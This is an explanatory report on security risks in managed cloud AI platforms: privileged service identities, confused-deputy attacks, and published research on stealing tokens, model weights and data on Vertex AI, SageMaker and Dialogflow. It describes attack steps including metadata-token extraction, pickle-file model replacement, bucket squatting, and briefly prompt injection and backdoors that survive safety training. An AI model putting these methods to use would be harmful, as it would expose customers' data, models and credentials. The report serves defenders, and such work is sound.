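# Securing managed cloud AI platforms: privileged identities, training data and model weights

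## What a managed AI platform holds and who can reach it

A managed AI platform is a cloud service that trains, stores or runs machine learning models for customers on machines the provider operates. The customer supplies data and code, or only a prompt, and the provider supplies processors, storage and the software that connects them. Few organisations have the specialised chips, data and engineers that a large model needs, so most rent access to a platform.

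Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model. The same platform usually holds the training data and the accounts that have rights over both the data and the weights. Many of those accounts are service identities, which software uses instead of a person. Some are also privileged identities, whose misuse would expose or alter many resources at once. An intruder may gain more from one of these than from any single file.

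### The main services and their current names

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells two managed AI platforms. Customers use Amazon SageMaker AI to build, train and deploy their own models. According to AWS's *What is Amazon SageMaker AI?*, the service was renamed from Amazon SageMaker on 3 December 2024, and the old name now refers to a wider platform for data, analytics and AI. The old name still appears in the service's commands, addresses and access policies. Customers use Amazon Bedrock to build applications on existing models. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* that Bedrock was serving Amazon's own Ergo model and that OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber was being added.

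Google's platform was Vertex AI until 22 April 2026, when it became part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list dozens of new names. Vertex AI Agent Engine, which hosts AI agents, is now Agent Runtime. Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads a computation over many machines, is now Ray on Agent Platform. Security research published before that date uses the old names.

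Microsoft's AI platform began as Azure AI Studio in November 2023, became Azure AI Foundry a year later and has been Microsoft Foundry since November 2025, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft describes it as a single place to manage agents, models and tools. Directions on Microsoft's *Foundry* has a separate entry for Azure Machine Learning, where customers build and run their own models.

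Besides these three, specialist inference providers such as Fireworks AI run models for customers who want to use a model without managing the machines it runs on. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, also offers hosting.

### Identities, roles and permissions

Every request to a cloud service comes from an identity, human or software. A permission is the right to perform one kind of action, such as reading a file or deleting a model. A role is a named set of permissions. An administrator grants a role to an identity, either across a whole project or on one resource.

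Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* describes how a customer can create a role whose only permission is to request predictions, and grant it to a service identity on one endpoint (the network address where a deployed model takes requests). That identity can call the model but cannot replace it or switch it off. By contrast, the platform's ready-made administrator role contains hundreds of permissions, including exporting models and datasets, starting training jobs and changing who else may use an endpoint. Google recommends custom roles because the ready-made ones often contain more permissions than the holder needs.

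AWS uses the word "role" a little differently, to mean an identity that a person or a service can assume temporarily. The policies attached to a role list its permissions. When SageMaker AI runs a job for a customer, it assumes what AWS calls an execution role.

Access rights can also be divided between the control plane, the part of a cloud service that creates, changes and deletes resources and grants rights, and the part that runs the workloads, such as models. Microsoft Foundry keeps permissions for the two strictly separate, which makes it easier to let someone use a model without letting them reconfigure the project around it.

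### One model's route through a platform

Suppose an insurer builds a model on SageMaker AI to sort incoming claims. An employee, or a program with its own service identity, first copies several years of past claims into a bucket, a container for files in Amazon's storage service S3.

The claims need cleaning, so the team starts a processing job. The platform sets up machines, loads a packaged program (a container image) and runs it under the execution role the team named in its request. According to AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, such a role needs permission to list, read and write files in the bucket, fetch container images, and record logs and metrics. The training job that follows needs the same permissions. It reads the cleaned claims and writes the finished weights to an output location, often another bucket.

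AWS's first sample policy for each kind of job grants these permissions on every bucket and image store in the account. AWS then offers a narrower version that names particular ones. A customer who copies the first sample gives the claims job access to the payroll data too, if it is in the same account. Encrypting stored files does little to limit this access. If the input to a tuning job is encrypted, for instance, the execution role also needs permission to decrypt it, and code inside the job can read the plain text.

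Customers can use a ready-made policy, AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, instead of writing their own. AWS calls the policy's permissions "fairly broad". It limits reading and writing to buckets and files with "sagemaker" or "aws-glue" in their names, but lets the role list the contents of any bucket.

The next component is the model registry, where a platform keeps trained models and their versions. A person or an automated pipeline enters the new model there, and the entry records where the weights are. The training job may also be allowed to register the model itself. AWS publishes a policy for job roles that covers reading stored data, publishing model packages and invoking other programs in the account. Whoever controls a job with that policy could therefore both read the stored data and put a model forward for use.

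Finally, the insurer deploys the model to an endpoint. The platform copies the weights to serving machines, again under a role the insurer has passed to it, and the claims software starts sending requests. The claims software has its own identity, which ideally can only call the endpoint.

Google's platform works the same way with different identities. By default, a training container runs as the Custom Code Service Agent, an identity that Google creates and manages so that its service can act on a customer's resources. A container that serves predictions runs under another Google-managed account, which can read the model's files. Google Cloud tells customers not to rely on that account for anything more. Customers can substitute their own service account in either place, which lets them confine one team's jobs to one bucket. But batch inference, in which a model processes a stored set of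 inputs, still uses the service agent to reach storage, whatever account the customer has configured. A project can also have at most 20 custom accounts per region for each service, too few for a busy team to give every job its own.

An outsider can also divert weights between these steps. In March 2026 Google Cloud fixed a flaw in its Python library for the platform that affected customers who uploaded model files without specifying a storage bucket. An outsider could register the default bucket name first ("bucket squatting") and receive the files. The library now checks who owns the bucket and adds randomness to the default names.

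### Why code inherits the rights of its job

A program in the cloud rarely needs a stored password to reach other services from the same provider. When a job starts, the platform attaches an identity to the machine. Programs on the machine can then fetch an access token, a short-lived credential that lets whoever holds it act as that identity. They get the token from the metadata service, an address inside the machine that hands out that machine's tokens. To read a file, for example, a program sends the token with its request. The storage service verifies the token, checks what the identity may do, and allows or refuses the request.

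Nothing in that exchange establishes which program sent the request or who wrote that program. The insurer's own training script can obtain a token, but in general so can a software library that the script imports, or code hidden in a model file that it loads. Google Cloud states that a container using a custom account can reach anything the account can reach. Unless the customer has added restrictions, such as limits on which networks requests may come from, a thief can also copy the token and use it on another machine until it expires.

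A job may have far more rights than the person who starts it. XM Cyber, a security company, described how low-privileged users of Vertex AI could run code on a managed machine and extract the credentials of the service agent attached to it. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a user induces a program to use broad rights that the user lacks.

On AWS, a similar gap can open when someone launches a job. The person or program that starts it passes an execution role to SageMaker AI, and needs permission to pass that role. AWS's sample policy for notebooks (interactive workspaces where data scientists write and run code) allows the notebook to pass any role in the account, but only to SageMaker AI. AWS's tightened version restricts storage and container images but leaves the clause on passing roles just as broad. An intruder running code in such a notebook could start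 a training job under any other execution role in the account, including one with wider rights than the notebook has. This is an example of lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from the first system they reach to others. AWS's *Permissions* separates the notebook's role from the role for processing, training and tuning jobs, but the separation protects little if the notebook can freely pass the second role. Naming the permitted roles in the policy would close that route.

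### Five boundaries and six adversaries

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of who might attack such a service. It covers Model-as-a-Service, in which a provider delivers language models through the cloud. This is narrower than a managed AI platform because it leaves out much of the customer's own training work, but it includes fine-tuning, running models and the supply of outside components. The paper places six classes of adversary along five trust boundaries, which are lines between parties or components that do not trust each other, where access needs a check.

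The outermost boundary separates a client from the provider's interface. A query-only user can only send requests, but that can be enough to steal part of a model. For less than $20, researchers recovered one layer of OpenAI production models from the probabilities the interface returned with its answers. A customisation user can also upload training data to the provider's fine-tuning service. The provider typically stores the result as an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the larger model. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, was enough to break the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

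A second boundary separates tenants, the customers who share a provider's infrastructure. The adversary here is a side-channel observer, who cannot read other tenants' data but can measure its effects. Many providers save computation by caching the openings of recent prompts. If a prompt gets a faster answer than expected, someone else has probably sent the same opening, and the observer can reconstruct another tenant's prompt by guessing it piece by piece. An audit of 17 commercial providers in late 2024 detected caching at eight of them, seven of which shared the cache across users.

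The third boundary is inside the prompt. A developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the application fetches reach the model as one sequence of text. A content injector controls one of those documents, perhaps a web page containing an instruction to send the conversation to an outside address. Zhou and colleagues stress that nothing in current models enforces this boundary.

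The fourth runs between customer and provider. The provider, or a reseller between them, sees every prompt and can misreport what it delivers, such as by substituting a cheaper model. An audit of nine inference providers in mid-2024 found that 11 of 31 endpoints produced outputs statistically different from those of the model's published weights. A provider could also cause such a difference by compressing the weights to save money, so the result does not prove fraud. The customer would be unlikely to notice either substitution or compression.

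The last boundary, where the supply-chain attacker operates, separates the provider from its suppliers of data, models and software. A scan of Hugging Face's public collection found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts that run code when loaded. If a training job loads one, the code runs with the job's permissions.

Research effort is uneven across these classes. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, 65 involve the query-only user, five the supply-chain attacker and three the customisation user. They caution that their search covered some topics more completely than others, so the figures describe their collection and only roughly the field. (They also rate 50 defences, including those meant to protect customers from the provider, and compare published standards.)

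Two adversaries who matter in practice fall largely outside this scheme, because Zhou and colleagues exclude general cloud security unrelated to model serving. One is the holder of stolen cloud credentials. The platform treats this person as the customer, so the check at the outer boundary works as designed and grants whatever rights the credential carries. If those rights extend to the control plane, the thief can export the weights file directly instead of extracting the weights through repeated queries.

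Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) shows that attackers already steal credentials for AI services and proprietary AI data. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled numerous break-ins in March 2026 that it traced to a group it tracks as UNC6780, which stole both and tampered with widely used software packages. At a global healthcare organisation, Mandiant traced suspicious activity to a long-lived credential from the automated system that developers use to build and release software. Such credentials are attractive because they work until someone notices the theft and revokes them, whereas access tokens expire quickly.

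The other is the insider, who doesn't need to break in. An analyst at the insurer may need to read the claims bucket every day, and an engineer at the cloud provider may have maintenance access to the machines. Zhou and colleagues' dishonest provider comes closest, but that is a company misusing its position, while an insider may act against an honest employer. An insider and a thief with that insider's credentials can look the same in the logs. Narrow roles limit what either can take, and requiring two people to approve an export would stop a lone insider or a thief with one stolen login.

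### What theft and alteration cost

Zhou and colleagues distinguish six classes of asset. The damage depends on whether the attacker copies the asset or changes it.

| Asset | If an attacker steals it | If an attacker alters it |
|---|---|---|
| Model assets: weights, adapters, settings | The thief can run the model for free and probe it in private for weaknesses | The model gives wrong or harmful answers, perhaps only when a chosen phrase appears |
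| Application assets: the developer's instructions to the model, tool definitions | A rival can copy the product, and an attacker learns which tools it can operate | The application works for the attacker in every user's session |
| User data: prompts, uploaded files, outputs | Private or regulated information gets out | Users act on false records or answers |
| Training and customisation data | Confidential records leak, and nobody can recall them | Every model that later trains on the data inherits the fault |
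| Behaviour: what the model refuses, whose instructions come first | A rival can train an imitation on the outputs | The model complies with requests that it should refuse |
| Service resources: computing time, quota, billing | The victim pays for the thief's use, as in LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run language models | The service stalls, or the bill misstates what the customer used |

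An attacker who steals the insurer's model weights may also obtain some of its customers' claims, because models memorise some of their training data and attackers can sometimes extract the memorised text. Models memorise more when they are large or when the data contain repeats. Zhou and colleagues consider fine-tuning data especially exposed because fine-tuning datasets tend to be small and repetitive.

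Theft leaves the original in place, so the owner may learn of it only from access logs, and cannot undo it. The owner can in principle reverse an alteration, provided they notice it, know when it happened and have a clean copy from before. Altered weights are hard to notice because they look like any other large file of numbers, and the model may pass every ordinary test. Experiments have also shown that safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model. The execution roles described earlier allow both reading and writing, so an attacker can often use one hijacked job for either theft or alteration.

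A platform also holds many credentials, which are not among the six classes. These include access tokens and secrets, which are the stored passwords, keys and tokens that software uses to reach other systems. Microsoft keeps the keys for Foundry's outside connections in a vault it manages, unless the customer connects its own. A thief who obtains a secret can reach any system it opens, which may be a database or business application outside the AI platform.

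### Who looks after which part

Cloud providers and their customers each secure what they control, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. When a company calls a model through a public interface, Zhou and colleagues assign control of the model, the serving machines and the interface to the provider, and control of the application that assembles the prompts to the developer. In a private deployment, common in finance, healthcare and government, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits, and the customer takes on more of the security work. For the insurer's training job, the provider has to secure the machines and isolate tenants from one another, while the insurer decides which role the job gets, which data that role can reach and what code goes into the container. Default settings make this division less clear. The provider creates a service agent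 and chooses its initial rights, but the agent acts on the customer's data, and a customer who has never looked at it may not know what it can do. The contract determines who is responsible in such cases, and the terms differ between providers.

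## Google Vertex AI: platform-created identities that low-privileged users could take over

When a customer starts using a service, Google adds an account called a service agent and gives it a role across the whole project, so that the service works without further setup. In 2026 three security companies showed how someone could take over a service agent, or a shared environment that Google manages for the customer. They demonstrated the attacks in tests, and none reported real misuse. All three sell products that look for this kind of access.

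### From editing an agent to reading the project's storage

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), written for XM Cyber, reports two findings. One concerns Agent Engine (now Agent Runtime), which runs customers' AI agents on machines that Google manages. An agent is a language model that can call tools, which are functions for tasks such as converting a currency or looking up an order. Developers write the tools in Python. Google's Agent Development Kit packs the code into a file and uploads it to a storage bucket, and the platform loads it from there.

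The attacker starts with an account that has permission to update an existing agent (aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update). They replace the agent with a version that has extra code in one tool, which opens a remote connection to the attacker. Shparaga and Hasson hid theirs in a currency converter. The code runs when someone, perhaps an ordinary user, asks a question that makes the model call that tool. The attacker then has a command line on the machine and can request an access token from its metadata service. The token belongs to the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, the identity that Google attaches to these agents by default.

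Deploying an agent normally also requires permission to write to the bucket that holds the upload. But the platform accepted a public bucket from any account, so the attacker needed no storage rights in the victim's project.

With the token, the attacker could list and read, but not change, files in the project's storage buckets. They could also read every chat session and the memories that agents keep between sessions. According to Google Cloud's list of permissions, the token also allowed them to create, change and delete memories. The attacker could probably plant a false memory in another agent, although Shparaga and Hasson discuss only reading memories.

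If the insurer ran a claims chatbot on this platform, a contractor who maintained the chatbot could read the bucket of past claims, and any other bucket in the project, without holding a storage role.

### From Viewer to root on a Ray cluster

The other finding concerns Ray on Vertex AI (now Ray on Agent Platform). A Ray cluster has a head node that coordinates the other machines. When a customer set up a cluster, the platform assigned the head node the Custom Code Service Agent, the default identity for training containers.

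Here the attacker needed only two permissions, to list clusters and to view the details of one. Both belong to the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is meant for read-only access. But a cluster's page in Google's web console gave Viewers a link to a "Head node interactive shell", which opened a command line with root privileges, meaning full control of that machine. The Viewer did not have to upload anything or wait for another user to act. A request to the metadata service then returned the service agent's token.

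That service agent's role includes some of the most dangerous permissions in a project. They let the role's holder obtain access tokens for other service accounts and sign data in their name, so an attacker might move from one account to the next until reaching one that controls the whole project. Shparaga and Hasson tried to use these permissions and could not, because the token from the head node was not valid for identity management. A Google token's scope lists the services it is valid for, and a request succeeds only if both the scope and the account's role allow it.

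The service agent's access token was valid for storage, logs and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, so a user with the Viewer role could read and write in all three. According to Google Cloud's list, the service agent's role allows it to create, overwrite and delete files and edit table data. At the insurer, someone with the Viewer role could have edited the claims data before the next training run, and any log of the change would have named the service agent.

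Google replied that the services were "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. Shparaga and Hasson advise customers to limit the cluster permissions to people who need to run code, restrict who can update agents, and turn on the platform's threat detection for agents.

### What the service agent could see on Google's side

The attack in Unit 42's *Double Agents* starts with more access, because it requires permission to deploy an agent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built and deployed its own agent to test a different threat, in which a customer deploys an agent that somebody else wrote. Developers share ready-made agents, and an attacker can disguise malware as a useful one. The test agent had a tool that requested the service agent's token and returned it in the test agent's reply.

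The token belonged to the same service agent that Shparaga and Hasson had reached, and Unit 42 used it to read every bucket in the customer's project. The article overstates this step by calling it "From Agent to Storage Admin", since the four storage permissions it names allow only listing and reading.

Unit 42 also found the names of private, Google-owned collections of container images in the deployment logs. The service agent could open these collections, but an ordinary user account could not. The researchers downloaded the images at the core of the agent service and found the names of many other restricted images. An attacker could study the downloaded code for further flaws.

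Each deployed agent runs in a tenant project, which Google manages and dedicates to that agent. The service agent could also read that project's storage, which held the deployed agent's build files. One of these files named internal Google projects and buckets. The researchers tried to open one of those buckets and failed. They also found the agent's code stored as a pickle file, a Python format that can run code when loaded. Someone who replaced that file might be able to run their own code inside the agent, but the researchers did not test this.

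The most serious possibility was that the service agent could alter the images Google uses for every customer. Google told Unit 42 that its controls prevent this and that nobody can override them. If that is correct, the weakness exposed some of Google's code and internal names but did not let an attacker get from one customer to another.

The token scopes on Agent Engine were much wider than on the Ray cluster, where narrow scopes had limited a powerful role. By default the agent's token was valid for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and the customer could not change this. The researchers still couldn't read anyone's mail, because the service agent had no permissions in those services. A customer could remove that protection by accident. If an administrator shared a Drive folder with the service agent to get one agent working, the code of other agents using that identity could probably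 open the folder too. Such sharing is plausible, because Google Cloud tells customers who want the platform to use a spreadsheet as data to share it with another of its service agents.

### One edit right and every chatbot in a project

Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a separate Google Cloud service for building customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. Developers can add pieces of Python, called Code Blocks, to a conversation. This requires one permission, dialogflow.playbooks.update, which an administrator can limit to a single chatbot.

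That limit gave little protection. Google ran the Code Blocks of all chatbots in a project in one shared environment, which customers could not inspect or control. A program in that environment added its own code to each block and ran the result. The program's file was writable, so a Code Block could replace it with an altered version. The attacker's version would then process every Code Block in the project. It could read conversations and send them elsewhere, or make a chatbot ask a user to re-enter a password.

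The attacker could then restore the original Code Block, so that the console looked normal while the altered program kept running. Google's logging service recorded neither the replacement nor the injected code.

The attack required existing edit rights, so the realistic attacker was an insider or someone using a stolen developer account (The Hacker News, 2026). It did not affect chatbots without Code Blocks.

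Varonis found two more weaknesses in the shared environment. Customers can use VPC Service Controls, a network perimeter around their Google Cloud services, to stop data from leaving. The shared environment was outside that perimeter and had open access to the internet, so data could still leave even when the perimeter was configured correctly. Code in the environment could also reach the metadata service and get a token, but the token belonged to a Google account with few rights, so this weakness was less serious.

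Varonis reported the problem in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and finished the work in June. A Google Cloud spokesperson said in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) that the company knew of no customer compromise and that customers did not need to act. Varonis still recommends reviewing old logs for unexpected playbook updates. This seems sensible, because the update that started such an attack would have left a record, even though replacing the file did not.

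### How the service agent becomes a confused deputy

A token from the head node identifies the service agent, not the person with the Viewer role running the commands. Google checked that person's own rights earlier, but only for opening the shell. The service agent is the deputy, and the person can now use its rights to make requests they could not have made directly.

Google Cloud openly states that a running job or agent has its own identity, and that the permissions of that identity, not those of the person who created the job, determine what it can reach. This is useful because a training job may continue long after the employee who started it has logged off, and a chatbot serves members of the public who have no Google Cloud account. But the design is safe only if taking control of a job is about as hard as obtaining the job's permissions directly. On Agent Engine, a user with permission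 to edit one agent was able to read the whole project's storage, and on Ray, a user with permission to view a cluster was able to change the project's data.

In the simplest confused deputy attack, the attacker only influences what the deputy does, so reading a file that the deputy would not normally open might be difficult. In the XM Cyber and Unit 42 tests, however, the attackers obtained the deputy's token and could make any request that its role and scope allowed.

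The Dialogflow flaw fits the pattern less well, because the deputy was a shared program and the attacker did not need its token. The flaw was mainly a failure to isolate one chatbot from another. Still, someone allowed to edit one chatbot with Code Blocks could control the program that handled conversations for every such chatbot.

A customer can close the gap by narrowing the deputy's rights or by treating the right to direct it as privileged. A developer can also have the software pass along the user's identity, so that the last system in the chain checks that user's permissions. Microsoft recommends this when an agent acts for a signed-in user, and tells developers not to "use a backend identity to bypass user permissions" without a clear reason and an explicit control. The approach would not help with an overnight training job, which has no user present.

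### Is a wide default a flaw?

Google's documentation could support a fuller defence than "working as intended". Permission to update an agent includes permission to replace its code, and code on any cloud can use the identity of the machine it runs on. On this view, Shparaga and Hasson's first attacker already had the right to run code as the service agent. Google Cloud also makes the project the main unit of access control. For most resource types on the platform, customers cannot grant access to individual items, and any authorised user in a project can change or delete a model that a colleague registered. A customer who wants to keep payroll data away from the chatbot team can put the data and the team in separate projects.

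A narrow default also has a practical drawback, because a new customer's first job fails until somebody works out which permission is missing. Administrators in a hurry may respond by granting far more access than the job needs.

This defence is fairly convincing on the step from updating an agent to running code, but weaker on how much that code can then access. A currency converter doesn't need to read every bucket in a project, and Google already runs prediction containers with far less access.

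The defence fails for Ray. Google Cloud warns that the right to create custom training jobs is "highly privileged" because it effectively gives editor-level access to storage and BigQuery. An administrator who reads the warning can grant that right carefully, but doing so would not have helped against the Ray attack, which needed no right to create anything. Customers use the Viewer role to give people in the same project different levels of access, and a role meant for looking at resources should not give someone a root shell.

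Google has also treated similar paths as flaws elsewhere. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-12952* reproduces the public record of a Dialogflow CX vulnerability, which Google fixed in February 2025. Developers who could edit webhooks (connections to outside services) could make them use the service agent's token, which extended the developers' rights from one agent to the project. The same year, the security company Tenable described a related problem in which users who could edit a chatbot's tools could run programs elsewhere in Google Cloud through the service agent. In a third, more severe case, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764*, a user with certain roles could potentially take over a whole project by importing a specially made playbook. The record lists a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and a patch date of 15 March 2026.

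These cases don't quite prove that Google is inconsistent. An administrator would not expect that permission to edit a webhook includes the service agent's authority, whereas permission to replace an agent's code plainly includes running that code. The webhook record also mentions costs to the producer project, which Google runs. But if the test is whether a permission grants unexpected authority, the Ray shell meets it at least as clearly as the webhook did.

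### What the defaults are now

After Unit 42's report, Google changed its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses and for what. It also recommended that customers replace each agent's default service account with their own, which Unit 42 considers an effective remedy. Google has since changed the deployment process of its Agent Development Kit, so Unit 42's published code may no longer work.

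The old default remains available. According to the July 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents*, agents that use service accounts run under either the Reasoning Engine Service Agent or an account the customer supplies. Ray code still ran under the Custom Code Service Agent, according to documentation from the same month. Customers can check in their own console whether a user with the Viewer role still sees the link to the shell.

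Google has also added a narrower option, agent identity, which gives each agent its own account. The table compares what each identity can access without further grants.

| Identity | What runs under it | Access to stored files | Other notable rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Agents without an identity or account of their own | Read every bucket in the project, as Shparaga and Hasson found in January 2026 | Read all chats; read and change memories |
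| Custom Code Service Agent | Training jobs and Ray code | Read, write and delete across the project | Read and change BigQuery tables |
| Agent identity | One agent | None listed | That agent's own sessions, memories and logs; use of models |
| Prediction account | A container serving a custom model | The model's files | None that customers should rely on |

Customers must opt in to agent identity when they create an agent. In November 2025, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommended it for test environments only, and the July 2026 documentation still listed it as a preview. Unlike ordinary service accounts, agent identities cannot be impersonated, and developers cannot create long-lived keys for them.

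Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* adds that each token is tied to a certificate in the agent's own environment, so requests fail if a thief copies the token and uses it elsewhere. Customers can switch this protection off, but Google strongly discourages it. The certificate would have hindered Unit 42, whose agent returned its token in a reply. It would probably not have stopped Shparaga and Hasson, who had a command line inside the agent's environment and could have sent requests from there. The narrow default rights would have limited both attacks.

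Even when a customer attaches their own account, Google Cloud still uses its own default account to fetch container images. To use the attached account for serving predictions, the customer must first make the platform's main service agent an administrator of it. Someone who took over that service agent might be able to reach the customer's account too.

Google Cloud states that an agent loses all access to the public internet when a customer puts Agent Runtime behind VPC Service Controls. That would block the remote connection in the XM Cyber test, but it would not stop an agent from including stolen data in its answers. The Dialogflow case is also a reason to test whether a particular environment is inside the perimeter.

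Giving identities fewer permissions protects models as well as data. The Custom Code Service Agent's role includes permission to export models, and Unit 42 had earlier shown that a malicious model deployed in Vertex AI could exfiltrate a customer's other fine-tuned models.

### The same risk on AWS and Azure

AWS lets customers choose the permissions in a job's execution role, though many are likely to start from the broad sample policies described earlier. The sample that lets a notebook pass any role to SageMaker AI creates the same kind of gap as Google's service agents. This conclusion comes from the text of the sample policies, not from a demonstrated attack like those on Google's platform. AWS customers can narrow the roles, whereas a Google customer who finds a service agent too powerful generally has to replace it with another account.

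On Azure, developers can attach a managed identity to an application, which lets it obtain tokens without a stored password. Code in the application can then use any rights the customer has given that identity, so the confused deputy problem can arise there too. Microsoft, like Google, has introduced a separate type of identity for AI agents. Microsoft's tools let administrators review what each agent can reach and disable it. This makes agents with excessive rights easier to find, but someone still has to decide which rights each agent needs.

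## Model theft and tampering inside a customer's own cloud account

In the tests on Google's platform, the attackers already had some permission to view or edit a customer's resources. An outsider can gain similar access through a malicious model, because loading a model often runs its author's code with the permissions of the job or server that loads it. Those permissions may include access to the customer's other models.

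### Why a model file can be a program

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, but running it also requires instructions for how the numbers fit together and what to do with an input. Many Python libraries save both with pickle, a standard tool for storing objects from a running program. A pickle file is in effect a short program that rebuilds the objects, and it can also call other functions. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* explains that an attacker's code in such a file runs as soon as someone loads it, before the software can check what it has loaded. Joblib, another common tool, has the same weakness because it uses pickle.

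An author's code can also arrive outside the weights file. A model on Vertex AI comes with a container image that serves its predictions. Some models on public sharing sites come with Python files that define an unusual design, and the user's software downloads and runs them if the user allows it. (Datasets can carry code too, and an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with one.)

On a poorly isolated platform, such code can reach systems outside the customer's account. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, the security company Praetorian describes how its testers opened a trial account on an unnamed platform and deployed a model that fetched and ran code from a web address included in a request. From the model's container, they could reach the provider's internal services and databases.

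### ModeLeak: from one deployed model to all the others

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* (November 2024) describes how one poisoned model on Vertex AI could expose every other deployed model in a project. The researchers took a harmless model, replaced its container image with one that opened a remote connection to them, and imported the result into their test project's model registry. In a real attack, an employee of the victim might find the altered model in a public repository and import it.

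After deploying the model, the researchers had a command line in the tenant project where it ran. Their code used the prediction account, which had read-only access. They tried to create, change and delete workloads, but every attempt failed.

Read access was enough to steal models. The researchers could use the account to list the three clusters (groups of machines) in the tenant project and see which container images they were running. They could then use its token to download those images to a machine elsewhere. They could access the image of every model deployed in the project, including other teams' models.

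The platform stored a copy of each deployed model's weights in storage buckets in the same tenant project, and the account could read these too. The files included adapters for fine-tuned language models. An intruder could take these adapters even though Google's console did not let customers export such models. An adapter is of little use without the base model it modifies, so the loss is greatest when the thief can also get the base model.

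Unit 42 also found that anyone with permission to create a training job could take over the Custom Code Service Agent, a default identity with broad permissions. XM Cyber later reached the same identity through Ray.

Unit 42 said Google had fixed both problems but did not describe the changes. It advised customers to let very few people deploy models in projects that hold sensitive ones, and to keep test environments separate from production. A separate test project would probably have contained the theft, since the stolen models were all in the project where the researchers had deployed theirs.

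### Replacing a model during upload

ModeLeak worked only if someone chose the attacker's model, whereas the bucket-squatting flaw that Unit 42 disclosed in June 2026 let an outsider replace a model the customer had trained. Anyone with a Google Cloud project could try this if they knew the victim's project ID, and these IDs are often easy to find.

The flaw was in the Python library that customers use to work with Vertex AI. Before registering a model, the library copies its files to a storage bucket. If the customer had not chosen a bucket, the library built a name from the project ID and the region, then checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so an attacker could create the expected bucket first and open it to every Google Cloud user. The library would then upload the victim's model to the attacker's bucket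 without warning.

At that point the attacker had a copy of the model. To tamper with it as well, they had to replace the file before Vertex AI read it, about two and a half seconds later. Unit 42 set up a small program in the attacker's project that started whenever a file arrived. In the test, it detected the upload after 0.8 seconds and had replaced the model after 1.4 seconds. The victim then deployed the model as usual. When the serving container loaded the file, the attacker's code ran and sent out the container's access token.

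The attack could work only if the customer relied on the default bucket name and that bucket did not already exist in the region. A project new to Vertex AI in a region would often meet both conditions.

The stolen token belonged to the prediction account, the same type of identity the researchers had used in ModeLeak. It could still read the files of other deployed models, including one complete model with its trained weights. Google's 2024 fixes therefore either did not confine this account to its own deployment or did not last. The token also exposed the names of the victim's BigQuery tables and the lists of who could use the data.

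Unit 42 found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library, the latest at the time, and reported it on 5 March 2026. Google added a random string to the default bucket names in version 1.144.0 on 31 March and completed the fix on 15 April with version 1.148.0, which checks who owns the bucket. Customers have to update the library themselves because it runs wherever they install it. The Hacker News (2026) advises checking the version in notebooks and automated build jobs as well as in production. Customers can also name a bucket they control instead of using the default. Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

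A few months earlier, Google had fixed a similar problem in Vertex AI Experiments, a feature for recording training runs. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, the feature's predictable bucket names could let an outsider run code in another customer's environment and steal or poison models. Google released the fix in version 1.133.0, but the upload function still had the same kind of weakness in version 1.139.0. Google's bulletins for the platform did not list the upload flaw when The Hacker News reported on it, so a customer who relied on the bulletins might not have known to update.

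Unit 42 found the upload flaw with the help of a language model, which it told to look for code that creates or uses cloud resources based on predictable inputs. The researchers wrote that analysis that once took days is now much faster. Attackers can search public libraries the same way.

### Stealing and replacing models with ordinary credentials

An intruder who has a customer's credentials may not need a flaw in the platform to steal or tamper with models. X-Force Red, an IBM team that attacks clients' systems with their permission, has used stolen credentials to copy and replace models. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks on Amazon SageMaker, Azure Machine Learning and MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking experiments and storing models.

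| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker does | What the logs could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a model from SageMaker | AWS keys that can read SageMaker and S3 storage | Finds a model in the registry and downloads its files | One identity lists models, looks up the details of one and downloads files within 24 hours |
| Replace a model on SageMaker | AWS keys that can read SageMaker and write to S3 | Downloads the files, alters a pickle file and uploads it to the same place | The same sequence, plus an upload |
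| Take over a SageMaker notebook | AWS keys with the AmazonSageMakerFullAccess policy | Attaches a start-up script and restarts the notebook | One identity creates a start-up configuration, then stops, updates and starts a notebook |
| Replace a model on Azure Machine Learning | A data scientist's access token | Downloads the files, alters a pickle file and uploads it to the same place | One account looks up models and storage locations, then downloads and uploads files |
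| Steal a model from MLflow | A username and password | Lists the stored models and downloads one | Searches for models, then requests for their files |

The attacker could replace a model on SageMaker without permission to change anything in SageMaker itself. The model's registry entry points to files in a storage bucket and does not change when someone overwrites them. If the insurer let only two senior engineers register models but let every training job write to the bucket, anyone who controlled a training job could replace the claims model. The attacker's code would then run the next time someone deployed the model.

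The credentials in these scenarios came from ordinary mistakes. Employees had left AWS keys in public GitHub and GitLab accounts. A data scientist had stored the MLflow password as plain text in a notebook on Azure, so an intruder who got into the notebook could also get into the MLflow server. Another data scientist gave up an Azure token in a phishing attack.

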